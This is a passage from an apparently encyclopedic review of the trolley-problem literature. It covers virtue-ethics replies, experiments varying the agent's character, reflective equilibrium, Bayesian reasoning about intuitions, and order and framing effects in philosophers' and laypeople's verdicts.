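Critics often object that virtue ethics gives no guidance when virtues conflict. In Switch, benevolence towards the five seems to favour turning the trolley, and justice towards the one seems to forbid it. Hursthouse replies that deontologists have the same difficulty when their rules conflict. Virtue ethicists and deontologists can both say that someone with practical wisdom will often see that the conflict is only apparent. If a dilemma has no resolution, a theory that offers one is mistaken. In *Normative Virtue Ethics* (1996), she argues that virtue ethics can resolve the dilemmas that have a resolution without assuming that all of them do.

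This reply is less convincing for trolley cases than for ethics in general. Foot and Thomson stated which consideration wins and why, so a new case could prove them wrong. If a virtue ethicist says only that a wise person will see what to do, no verdict can count against her. Van Zyl's account is easier to test, since anyone convinced that the bystander must push the heavy man has a reason to reject it. But it is unclear how she knows what a virtuous person would think. If we deny that someone who would push is virtuous on the grounds that pushing is wrong, we cannot then appeal to the virtuous person to explain why it is wrong.

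Hursthouse tries to avoid this circle by tying the virtues to what human beings need to live well. Duclos (2013), in *Virtue Ethics and Action Guidance*, objects that her attempt to give the virtues a basis independent of culture makes the theory less able to guide action. Curzer (2023), who favours a "realistic" virtue ethics, rejects her criterion of right action because it relies on an ideal character that real people never achieve. For example, it is hard to say what a virtuous surgeon would do in the place of Thomson's repentant surgeon, who poisoned his own five patients, because she would never have poisoned them.

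*Virtue Ethics and Right Action* (2003) describes a further objection, that a theory based on character seems unable to assess a single act because character shows itself only in many acts over a long time. Virtue ethicists can use the same point in their defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "reckless" to attribute a virtue to someone after observing one act, especially without knowing her reasons. One answer to a trolley problem therefore cannot show that someone is virtuous, or that virtue ethics makes people choose well or badly.

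Virtue ethicists can defend a claim about whole lives. Hursthouse calls the virtues "the only reliable bet" for a good life, though she does not think they guarantee one. Researchers could in principle test this by following people for decades. But virtue ethicists usually count acting virtuously as part of living well, so a fair test would need a measure of a good life that their opponents also accepted.

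### Experiments that vary character

Standard trolley cases give no information about the bystander's character, so answers to them cannot show how much character matters to people. Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed in 2014 that people reach moral judgments by combining quick evaluations of the agent, the deed and the consequences. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested this with eight versions of each story, one for every combination of good or bad agent, deed and consequences.

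In one story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. Depending on the version, the man has been loyal or unfaithful to his wife, and he tells her the truth about what the doctor said or lies. It then turns out to be a false alarm, or he is ill and she has the first symptoms. In the other story, a thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He calms the thief or cripples him, and the other passengers and the pilot live or die. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the man's conduct was.

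*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to everyday driving, as part of research on how self-driving cars should behave. In one story, a parent who is either caring or abusive is taking a child to school, either stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and either arrives on time or has a minor collision. Professional ethicists read the stories or watched them as video clips, and students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points the good version of each component added to the average rating.

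| Study | People | Agent | Deed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubljević and colleagues, syphilis, all eight versions each | 525 | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Dubljević and colleagues, syphilis, one version each | 786 | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Dubljević and colleagues, hijacking, one version each | 786 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, ethicists, text | 231 | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
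| Cecchini and colleagues, ethicists, video | 226 | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, students, personal ratings | 146 | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The agent's character affected the ratings every time, but the effect sizes vary too much to support any general ranking of the three components. Ethicists who read the driving stories even rated breaking traffic rules above obeying them, and Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for this. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) had earlier surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, using very similar texts, and found the opposite. In that survey, obeying the rules raised the rating by 2.73 points, more than either of the other components. Cecchini and colleagues also acknowledge that their extreme descriptions of character may have exaggerated its effect.

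These results do not support Hursthouse. Her criterion is what a virtuous person would do, whoever is actually acting. If a virtuous man would tell his wife about the syphilis, then an adulterer who tells her also does the right thing, and his past affairs should not make telling her less acceptable, but participants' ratings did depend on his past. Slote's view fits the hijacking story better, because there the experimenters varied the instructor's motive. A deontologist could reply that in both stories people let their opinion of the man distort their judgment of what he did.

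The studies also asked participants how much motives, duties and consequences matter to them, and used the answers to identify their preferred moral theory. In the syphilis story, people who cared more about motives reacted more strongly to the man's infidelity. Among the philosophers and ethicists who judged the driving stories, the preferred theory made no detectable difference to the weight they gave each component. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the ethicists may have agreed because so little was at stake. Sacrificial dilemmas seem to divide philosophers more. In Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel's study of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, consequentialists endorsed sacrificial harm more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists did, according to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on moral dilemmas.

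## How a verdict about an artificial case counts for or against a theory

Philosophers who disagree about Footbridge mostly use the same method. They work out what a theory implies about the case, compare this with their own verdict, and, if the two conflict, give up either the theory or the verdict. How heavily a verdict counts against a theory depends on how likely people are to judge such cases correctly and on whether a conclusion about Footbridge also holds in other situations.

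### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

Baltzly (2021), in *Trolleyology as First Philosophy*, describes a series of cases for teaching this method to beginners. A lifeguard can save either one drowning swimmer or five, and students agree that she should save the five because there are more of them. In the next case, she can reach the five in time only by driving over a hiker trapped under a fallen tree limb. Most students now say that she should not do so, because killing someone is worse than letting someone die.

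A third case counts against this principle. A bystander secretly has an antidote that would save a poisoned patient. If she keeps quiet, he will die and his organs will save five others. She would only be letting him die, just as the lifeguard lets one swimmer die, yet many students say she should give him the antidote. They conclude that it also matters whether someone intends a death. They then compare Switch with a version of Footbridge in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the heavy man, and this leads them to a ban on using people.

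The hardest puzzle comes from comparing Switch with the case of the trapped hiker. The lifeguard does not intend the hiker's death or use him for anything, so if she may not drive over him, it is hard to see why the bystander may send a trolley into the workman. Baltzly's students often conclude that the trolley already threatens everyone on both tracks, and that the bystander only steers it to where it will do the least harm. Thomson proposed a similar answer in 1985.

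After five cases the students have about five principles, and they should be suspicious, because anyone who adds a principle after each case can fit any set of verdicts, including mistaken ones. A principle gains more support if it gives the right answer in a case that nobody had in mind when formulating it. Thomson's bystander case was such a test for Foot's ranking of duties, and the ranking failed it if Thomson's 1985 verdict is correct.

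The American philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. People reach it when their principles agree with their considered judgments about cases, after revising each in light of the other, with no principle or judgment exempt from revision. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, gives an example in which a principle might overturn a first reaction. In a storm, a rescuer can save one person on a rock or five in a boat. Most people would go straight to the boat. But someone committed to equality might give each of the six a number and roll a die, saving the person on the rock if it lands on 1 and the five if it lands on anything else.

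Verdicts can also weaken when people think longer about the case. Sackris and Dale (2024), in *Some Socratic Modesty*, report that about two-thirds of their students endorse throwing the switch but become less sure after reading a 1977 article by the philosopher John Taurek, who imagined asking one person to give up his life so that five strangers could live. That person might ask for whom the five deaths would be worse, since his own death would be far worse for him. Taurek thought the person would do nothing wrong by refusing, and asked why a third party should then have to side with the five. This is only a classroom anecdote, and Taurek's question is about whether anyone *must* save the five, so a student could be persuaded by him and still think that the bystander may throw the switch.

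Reaching reflective equilibrium does not prove that the principles are true. Stuart Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, points out that equilibrium provides no argument against nihilism, the view that nothing has value. It shows only that the person is confident that nihilism is false. A bigot whose principles match his prejudices is in equilibrium too. The usual remedy is to add other considerations, such as psychological findings about where the verdicts come from, and to ask whether the whole set is still coherent.

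### Cases built like experiments

Kamm defends the cases' artificiality by comparing them with scientific experiments. In ordinary life the theories usually agree. Consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists all think doctors should treat their patients and not murder them, so a good doctor's everyday work can't show which theory is correct. Testing the theories requires a situation in which they give different answers, and such situations tend to be strange. Kamm also controls for distractions by stipulating that the one person is equal to each of the five in every morally relevant respect, so that nobody can justify the surgeon's killing the young man by supposing that he is a murderer or has a week to live.

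Kamm then changes one factor at a time. On Foot's ranking, the driver may turn the trolley because he would otherwise kill the five. But the driver differs from a bystander in two ways. He started the trolley, and he is still steering it when he has to choose. Kamm separates these factors by imagining that the driver has been thrown clear and has landed beside a switch. If he now does nothing, he lets the five die, but he will also have killed them because he started the trolley. Kamm thinks he is permitted to throw the switch.

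If she is right, Foot's ranking is too strict even for drivers. A small amendment would fix this by allowing people to kill to avoid becoming the killers of a larger number. But the amended ranking would still let the driver topple a heavy man off a bridge, which Kamm rejects, so she concludes that it matters how the victim comes to die as well as who would otherwise have killed the five. Someone who compared only Switch with Transplant could not have reached this conclusion, because those cases differ in too many ways.

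The measuring instrument is a weak point in the comparison with experiments. A chemist can read a thermometer without caring which theory the result supports, but Kamm designs the case, knows what each theory implies about it, and then consults her own judgment. A reader who accepts Thomson's later view that bystanders may not turn trolleys might well judge the case of the driver beside the switch differently.

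Dowding thinks this matters less than it seems, because philosophers normally use a case as one part of an argument, not as a decisive test. If readers don't share the author's intuition, the discussion starts from that disagreement. Disagreement about a single case also weakens an argument less when the argument compares cases. In the experiments by Joshua Greene that Dowding cites, about four-fifths of people approved of throwing the switch, but fewer than a third approved of saving the five in the contrasting cases. Even someone who rejects one of the majority verdicts can ask what explains the gap and whether it is reasonable.

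A case can also count against a theory that gives the right answer, so it isn't enough to compare the theory's answer with the intuitive one. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller called Jim, who must either kill one innocent person or let a captain kill twenty. Williams objected that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious and leaves Jim nothing to regret.

### What a verdict is worth as evidence

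The force of a verdict depends on how often people would reach it if it were false. Suppose that people would judge pushing the heavy man wrong with probability 0.8 if it is wrong, and with probability 0.4 if it is not. The numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × (0.8 ÷ 0.4)

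The verdict doubles the odds that pushing is wrong. Someone who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent. Someone who started at a probability of 10 percent should move to about 18 percent, and can reasonably still think that pushing is probably fine. Both gave the verdict the same weight, but they still disagree because they started from different probabilities.

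If people would reach the verdict just as often whether or not pushing is wrong, the verdict is no evidence either way, no matter how many people share it or how strongly they feel it. The table shows what happens to the confidence of someone who starts at 50 percent.

| Chance of the verdict if pushing is wrong | Chance if it is not wrong | Odds multiplied by | New probability that pushing is wrong |
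|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |

Most of the argument about trolley intuitions concerns the second column. The number there has to be how strongly one should expect people to condemn pushing if they are mistaken to do so. Nobody can estimate it by looking at worlds where pushing is permissible, since most philosophers think that if pushing is wrong, it could not have been permissible. A two-level consequentialist wants people brought up to recoil from pushing, so she will strongly expect them to condemn it even if they are mistaken. She will therefore put the number close to 0.8, which makes the verdict almost no evidence about what makes acts right. A deontologist who thinks people condemn pushing because they can see what is wrong with it will choose a much lower number.

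A verdict about an act can also change how probable a theory is. Suppose someone gives act-consequentialism a 30 percent chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, there is a 90 percent chance that pushing is wrong. Suppose also that the chance of a verdict against pushing is 0.8 if pushing is wrong and 0.4 if it is right. If act-consequentialism is true, pushing is right and the chance of the verdict is 0.4. If it is false, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 plus 0.1 × 0.4, which is 0.76. On learning the verdict, this person should lower the probability of act-consequentialism from 30 to about 18 percent. The verdict therefore counts against the theory but is far from refuting it. It doesn't help her choose between a rule-consequentialist theory and a deontological one that both forbid pushing, since it is equally likely on either.

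Collecting more verdicts can make up for the weakness of one, but only to the extent that the verdicts are independent. Suppose ten versions of Footbridge put the heavy man on a bridge, a balcony, a ladder and so on, and people condemn pushing him in all ten. If each verdict independently doubled the odds that pushing is wrong, the ten together would multiply those odds by 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who started at 50 percent would end up more than 99.9 percent sure.

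But the verdicts are not independent if all ten stories trigger the same reaction. Once someone has condemned pushing the man off the bridge, she will almost certainly condemn pushing him off the balcony, whether or not pushing is wrong. Suppose that after the first verdict, the chance that she condemns each further push is 0.98 if pushing is wrong and 0.95 if it is not. The nine further verdicts then multiply the odds that pushing is wrong by only about 1.3, so all ten together multiply them by about 2.6 instead of 1,024. If the two chances are equal, the nine extra verdicts add no evidence. More stories can reduce the effect of random errors in her judgment, but not of an error that affects every verdict.

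A survey of 10,000 people gives a better estimate of how common a verdict is than a survey of 100. But it gives much better evidence that the verdict is true only if the respondents are unlikely to all make the same mistake for the same reason. People who grew up with the same rules about violence may all have the same bias.

A variant is more useful if it removes a suspected cause of the reaction. In Kamm's variant of Footbridge, for example, the heavy man falls when someone presses a button, so nobody has to push him. People who object to pushing only because they dislike laying hands on a stranger should accept pressing the button, while people who object to using a man's body as a brake should still reject it. Kamm rejects it, which is some evidence that the shove does not explain her own verdict on Footbridge, though it doesn't show what explains other people's.

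### Who sets the standard

The standard used to score theories can decide in advance which one wins. Across Switch, Footbridge and Transplant, the ban on using people matches the usual verdict all three times, while act-consequentialist calculation matches it at most once. Scoring by survival reverses the ranking, because fifteen people live and three die under calculation, while seven live and eleven die under the ban. Both ways of scoring are circular, since deontologists built the ban to fit the verdicts and calculation aims at survival.

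Sackris and Dale argue that Greene's defence of pushing is circular. Greene holds that people who throw the switch are rightly applying a utilitarian rule, and that something morally irrelevant puts them off pushing the man. Sackris and Dale reply that nobody can call a feature irrelevant without already knowing which features are relevant. They ask how Greene can be sure even that throwing the switch is right in Switch, when a substantial minority of philosophers and laypeople have doubts. A deontologist who is sure that pushing is wrong in Footbridge faces the same question.

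A consequentialist can reject the intuition that pushing is wrong. J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1950s that common moral opinion contains superstition and confusion, and that an act-utilitarian should not be troubled by every clash with it. History gives this some support, since people have had strong intuitions in favour of slavery and against marriage between races. But a defender of any theory could dismiss unwelcome verdicts in the same way. A consequentialist who does so therefore needs to explain why people would condemn pushing even if it were right, without discrediting the intuitions that consequentialists themselves need.

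Consequentialists do need some intuitions. That death is bad, that five deaths are worse than one, and that a stranger's life matters as much as a friend's are claims most people accept without inferring them from anything. Deontologists can therefore answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that nobody in the dispute has a standard free of intuitions, and that the intuitions do not all favour deontology. The verdict that the lifeguard should save five swimmers rather than one fits consequentialism very well and is awkward for anyone who agrees with Taurek. Consequentialists may reply that they trust general intuitions more than reactions to vivid cases, but they then need a reason to think general intuitions are more often true. Many people find the principle that only outcomes matter less obvious once they have heard about Transplant.

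Kantians have a different answer, since they need not rely on verdicts about cases. *The Power of Example* explains that Kant thought someone deciding what to do should test the principle she proposes to act on by the Categorical Imperative, without using examples. In the best-known version of this test, she asks whether she could will that everyone act on the same principle. If the test is sound and rules out pushing, then agreement with the usual verdict on Footbridge is welcome but unnecessary. This answer escapes the circle but makes trolley cases irrelevant. Whether Kantians are right then depends on the arguments for the Categorical Imperative.

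### Whether a factor counts the same everywhere

Even a correct verdict about one case may not carry over to another. Philosophers often try to isolate a factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels gave the best-known example in 1975, to show that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. A man sets out to drown his young cousin. In one version he drowns him, and in the other he finds the boy already drowning and stands by while the boy dies. The man seems just as bad in both versions, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either.

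Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to arguments like this. As Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Rachels's argument works only if a factor makes the same contribution wherever it appears, so that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Moral factors may not work like that. If a woman is running from a murderer, it may make no moral difference whether she trips him into a pit or merely fails to warn him about it. But it would be rash to infer that tripping people into pits is generally no worse than failing to warn them.

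Brown illustrates the point with a view that he takes from Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person but bad in a vicious one. With some invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Happy | Unhappy | Difference happiness makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Vicious person | −6 | −2 | −4 |

If happiness always contributed the same amount, the two differences would be equal. Someone who studied only virtuous people would conclude that happiness is worth 8 points and would be badly wrong about everyone else.

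Brown argues that the simple adding rule behind such arguments is absurd in any case. The rule says that the value of two facts together is the value of the first plus the value of the second. But any fact combined with itself is just the same fact, so its value would have to be twice itself, which is possible only if the value is zero. The rule goes wrong because it counts overlapping parts twice. A corrected rule adds to the value of "she is virtuous" only the value of the part of "she is happy" that does not overlap with it, which is "if she is virtuous, she is happy". For a vicious person, that part is "if she is vicious, she is happy". These are different propositions and can have different values, so the corrected rule is consistent with Kant's view. It also does not support Rachels's argument, because it does not imply that a factor must make the same difference in every pair of cases.

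Kagan's objection also weakens Thomson's argument that an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference between Switch and Loop. The track may matter in Loop even if it is trivial elsewhere, because in Loop it makes the five's survival depend on the workman's body.

The objection does much less to protect act-consequentialism. Rachels wanted to show that a factor never matters, so he had to generalize from a pair of cases in which it makes no difference. A single pair in which it does make a difference is enough to show that it sometimes matters. Act-consequentialists hold that killing is never worse than letting die when the outcomes are equally good. That claim is false if it is wrong to drive over the hiker but permissible to let one swimmer drown in order to save five, even if the distinction makes no difference in other cases.

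Philosophers can also test whether factors interact by trying them in every combination, as Dubljević and colleagues did with their eight versions of each story. For example, a philosopher could vary whether the agent kills or lets die, whether the victim's body is useful, whether the agent started the danger, and whether there is physical contact. Testing every combination of these four factors, with two settings each, would take sixteen cases. The trolley literature contains many of these, but its contributors added them one at a time, usually to challenge a particular theory.

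The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is more pessimistic. As a particularist, he thinks good moral judgment needs few or no general principles. On his view, a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, as well as vary in weight. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if you stole it from the library. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, he argues that it is hopeless to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. The real case may share every feature that explained the verdict but have a further feature that changes it.

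Dancy also asks what sort of conclusion an imaginary case is supposed to establish. It might be a prima facie duty, W. D. Ross's term for a consideration that favours an act but that other considerations can outweigh. Or it might be a duty proper, which is what the agent should do all things considered. Footbridge could show that using someone always counts against an act, or only that the bystander must not push this man for these five. People who infer a general prohibition from Footbridge have usually not said which kind of duty they mean.

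In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Jackson (2016) says that Dancy allows cases a more modest use, as "reminders" of features that can matter. Someone with wide experience of real and imaginary cases has a checklist of such features. After thinking about Footbridge, a hospital manager might remember to ask whether a plan uses one patient for the benefit of others, without assuming that the answer settles the matter. Jackson thinks people can learn more than this from imaginary cases, even if Dancy is right about principles, and uses the American philosopher John Dewey's account of imagination to explain how.

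The reply to Kagan also works against Dancy, at least when the aim is to refute a theory. Act-consequentialists claim that their principle holds in every case, so a critic can test it in Footbridge without assuming that the verdict carries over to real life. Dancy's view instead threatens the attempt to build a replacement theory. If a feature can so easily count for an act in one case and against it in another, Kamm's principle might be correct about every trolley case ever imagined and still lead to bad decisions in a hospital. But particularists then have to explain how anyone learns from real cases, since those also differ from one another in countless ways.

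### What the cases stipulate away

Social scientists distinguish an experiment's internal validity from its external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which the result comes from what the experimenters varied and not from a flaw in the set-up. External validity is the degree to which the result holds in other settings. The philosopher James Wilson applied these terms to thought experiments in 2016, and Dowding does the same. Dowding's example is an experiment in which voters see a photograph of a candidate whose hair colour the researchers have altered. Even if the experiment is sound and hair colour changes people's choices, we may learn nothing from it about real elections, where voters know much more about the candidates.

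The internal validity of the Footbridge case is doubtful if readers don't accept what it stipulates. Someone who can't quite believe that a man's body would stop a trolley may condemn pushing him because she pictures six deaths instead of one, so her verdict is about a different case. Dowding thinks this problem grows as stories become more fantastic, because they leave so much unspecified. He adds that the order in which philosophers published their variants may have influenced their conclusions. Careful wording can reduce these problems.

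External validity is harder to secure. Dowding discusses a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. A philosopher who takes the story at face value might find nothing wrong with what they did, but that verdict would justify no conclusion about actual siblings, who can't be sure that the contraception will work, that the secret will keep or how they will feel later. Dowding rates the story's external validity at zero, and allows that one might say the same of every case that stipulates certainty. Fried (2012), in *What Does Matter*, raises a related complaint, that trolley cases assume known outcomes, identifiable victims and a single decision.

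One reply is that scientists also make unrealistic assumptions. Engineers use the law of the lever even though it assumes a rigid beam and no friction. But Dowding points out that an engineer can in principle calculate how much the friction will matter. Nobody has a formula for how much it matters that a real surgeon might be wrong about the diagnosis.

A better reply is to make the case for each application separately. The philosopher Peter Singer did this in 1972, when he argued that people who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child should also help the distant poor. He defended the comparison by considering whether distance matters and whether it matters that many others could help. Dowding suggests a difference that is harder to dismiss. If a child were drowning in the pond every day, it might be better to persuade people to build a fence than to keep wading in. Someone who wants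 to draw conclusions from Footbridge about medicine or war has to examine each difference between the cases in the same way.

The Kant scholar Allen Wood made a deeper objection to the method in a commentary on Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Kirchin (2017) explains in *Reading Parfit* that Parfit often refines moral principles by testing them against real or imagined situations, and that Wood doubts this is the best way to proceed. He argues that trolley cases leave out much of what people would need to know before deciding who should live. Readers don't learn how the six men came to be on the tracks, what they were entitled to expect, who had authority over the switch or who should have maintained the brakes. Without these details, readers have little to consider except the number of deaths and how they come about, so it is unsurprising that philosophers then find those two things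 important. Wood thinks a decent society's main task is to make sure that nobody faces such a choice.

Kamm answers that making sure people always have other options, however worthwhile, would not help anyone decide between theories. This seems right. Better brakes would save more lives than any principle about trolleys, but brakes sometimes fail, and then someone has to decide. Her answer does not show that the details Wood finds missing are irrelevant to the decision, though her method allows her to add them. Suppose the railway had assured the workman that the side track was out of use, while the five had ignored a warning to stay off the main line. Many people would then hesitate to turn the trolley, although the numbers and the causes of death are the same as before. If so, this second trolley case shows that a principle that mentions only numbers and causes is incomplete.

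## How stable the verdicts are

A verdict on the Switch case is poor evidence if it depends on which story someone read just before. Psychologists and philosophers test for this by giving different groups the same cases in a different order or with different wording. If the answers differ although nothing morally relevant has changed, they call the difference an order effect or a framing effect.

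### The order of the cases

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) varied the order of the dilemmas in three series. Order changed the answers in the series that repeated a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in the other two.

Later experiments found that people who have just condemned pushing the heavy man are less willing to approve of throwing the switch, but people who have just approved of throwing the switch are hardly more willing to approve of pushing. The table gives results that Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected from three research groups. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) compared Switch and Footbridge. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, presented five trolley cases from most to least acceptable or in reverse. Liao,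 Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, showed people Loop after either Switch or Footbridge.

| Experiment and case | Answer | Switch or most acceptable case first | Footbridge or least acceptable case first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanteri and colleagues, Switch | Turning is acceptable | 94% | 78% |
| Lanteri and colleagues, Switch | Turning is obligatory | 34% | 11% |
| Lanteri and colleagues, Footbridge | Pushing is acceptable | 46% | 48% |
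| Wiegmann and colleagues, Switch | He should not turn it | 32% | 68% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues, Footbridge | He should not push | 76% | 80% |
| Liao and colleagues, Loop | Turning is not permissible | 34% | 56% |

Wiegmann and colleagues found the largest shift for Switch, 36 points, but only 25 people saw each order, so the true shift could easily be 15 points or 55.

The Loop result matters most for the philosophical debate. Thomson uses Loop to argue against the ban on using people, and her argument relies on readers agreeing that the bystander may turn the trolley. Most people agree if they have just read Switch, but most disagree if they have just read Footbridge. Liao and colleagues conclude that intuitions about Loop are weaker evidence than philosophers have taken them to be. In a comment on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*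 (2012), the philosopher Michael Otsuka recalls suggesting in 2008 that moral philosophers might accept turning the trolley in Loop only because Thomson introduced the case alongside Switch. In an online test that counted only the first case each person saw, people split 50–50 on a very similar case.

Mihailov (2023) discusses an explanation, based on causal structure, for why Footbridge affects verdicts on Switch and not the reverse. Throwing the switch has two separate results, the rescue of the five and the death of the workman. In Footbridge, the heavy man's death is a step in the single causal chain that leads to the rescue. Someone who reads Switch on its own may think mainly about the rescue, while someone who has just read Footbridge may think mainly about the killing. If this is right, both readers understand Switch but give different weight to the rescue and the killing.

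Some order effects may be a sign of learning. Ezio Di Nucci gave people Thomson's case, in which the bystander can also turn the trolley on himself, and then the Switch case. Sackris and Dale report that over 60 percent were then unwilling to turn the trolley in Switch. Reading Thomson's case first may bring to mind her argument against the bystander turning the trolley. People who change their minds because of an argument aren't being irrational, even if the argument is bad.

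### Wording and joint evaluation

Differences in verdict caused by wording are harder to defend as learning. Petrinovich and O'Neill described the choices in terms of killing to half of their participants and in terms of saving to the other half. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced the answers.

People may also answer differently when they judge two cases together. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) divided 300 online participants into three groups. One group could turn a runaway boxcar away from three workmen and onto one, and 75.5 percent would do so. Another could save five people by opening a trapdoor under a large man, who would fall in front of the boxcar, and 41 percent would do so. The third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to act in only one. Only 18 percent of this group chose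 to turn the boxcar, while 45 percent chose to drop the man and 37 percent did nothing.

Most of the fall from 75.5 to 18 percent could happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that the 41 percent who would drop the man would also turn the boxcar, and would rather save five people than three. When both options are available, they will all choose to drop the man. That leaves 34.5 percent who would turn the boxcar but not drop anyone.

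| | Drop the man, saving five | Turn the boxcar, saving three | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the separate answers | 41% | 34.5% | 24.5% |
| Actual choices when judged together | 45% | 18% | 37% |

By this estimate, seeing the two cases together changed the answers of roughly one person in six, mostly towards doing nothing. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who face both cases look for a principle they can state. The doctrine of double effect, which permits turning the boxcar but not dropping the man, is not as easy to state as "save the most lives" or "do no harm".

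The researchers repeated the experiment, asking 201 people what they would do and 309 what they should do, and found a similar pattern. They then told everyone in the joint groups that their chosen option was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had chosen to do nothing, 37 dropped the man and 20 turned the boxcar. In a third experiment, with 330 people, those who saw one case rated turning the boxcar as more moral than dropping the man, by 6.0 to 5.0 on a ten-point scale. Those who compared the two cases slightly favoured dropping the man, by about half a point on a scale from −5 to 5. This reversal is not purely a framing effect, because the comparison gives people the relevant information that one option would save two more lives than the other.

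### Whether philosophers resist

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of two comparison groups, even though philosophers have thought about these cases before. Each group judged pairs of cases in different orders. Some pairs resembled Switch and Footbridge. Others concerned the difference between acts and omissions, or moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver is more to blame if he happens to kill someone.

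After everyone had read every case, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, as the core of the doctrine of double effect holds. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62 percent said it was worse, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen the push first. When the order of the moral luck cases also encouraged philosophers to distinguish between the cases in each pair, 70 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both orders discouraged this. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. Learning cannot easily explain these differences, since all the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered. In his blog post, Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophical skill in such cases is largely skill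 in finding principles to justify verdicts that have other causes.

This finding is the most damaging to the method of adjusting principles and verdicts to each other, but the follow-up study did not reproduce it. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time, 59 percent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed double effect, as did 62 percent of those who saw it second, a difference easily explained by chance. The new questionnaire left out the moral luck cases and added others, which may have affected the result. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the question. In one sign that the cases still influenced principles, philosophers who had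 read about a trapdoor were more likely than those who had read about a push to say that harming someone face to face is morally *better* than harming him impersonally (32 percent to 22 percent).

The order effects on the cases themselves did recur. Everyone rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Throwing the switch averaged 3.2 among people who read it first and 4.2 among those who read it second. The average for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of people who rated the switch and the push equally was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when it came second. For Switch and the trapdoor, the shares were 46 and 70 percent.

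Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for a kind of expertise that protects people from these effects and found none. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or called themselves experts on it, were as susceptible as the rest. Half of all participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half and were less likely to rate the two cases equally, but order affected them just as much.

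Reflection also made little difference in *Reflection-philosophy order effects and correlations across samples* (2025). Participants answered ten thought experiments from ethics and other fields, and taking a test of reflective thinking before rather than after them did not affect their answers. The study also compared four sources of participants and found that one supplied up to 18 times as many low-quality respondents as the others. This is a reason for some caution about Barak-Corren and colleagues' results, because they recruited everyone through Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the four sources. In their second experiment, about one participant in twelve couldn't say what they had just decided.

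Philosophers may be better than laypeople at ignoring wording. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, reports a preregistered experiment, meaning one planned before the data were collected. In one story, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read that he should make the noise, with the result described either as the five being saved or as the fisherman being killed. The wording had a statistically significant effect on laypeople but not on moral philosophers. Across all five stories, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the wording affected them. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers conceded that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

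The wording of the options swayed both philosophers and other academics on a problem about a disaster that threatens hundreds of people. One programme will save some of them for certain, and the other will save either everyone or nobody. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32 percent did when they described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the share fell from 83 to 43 percent.

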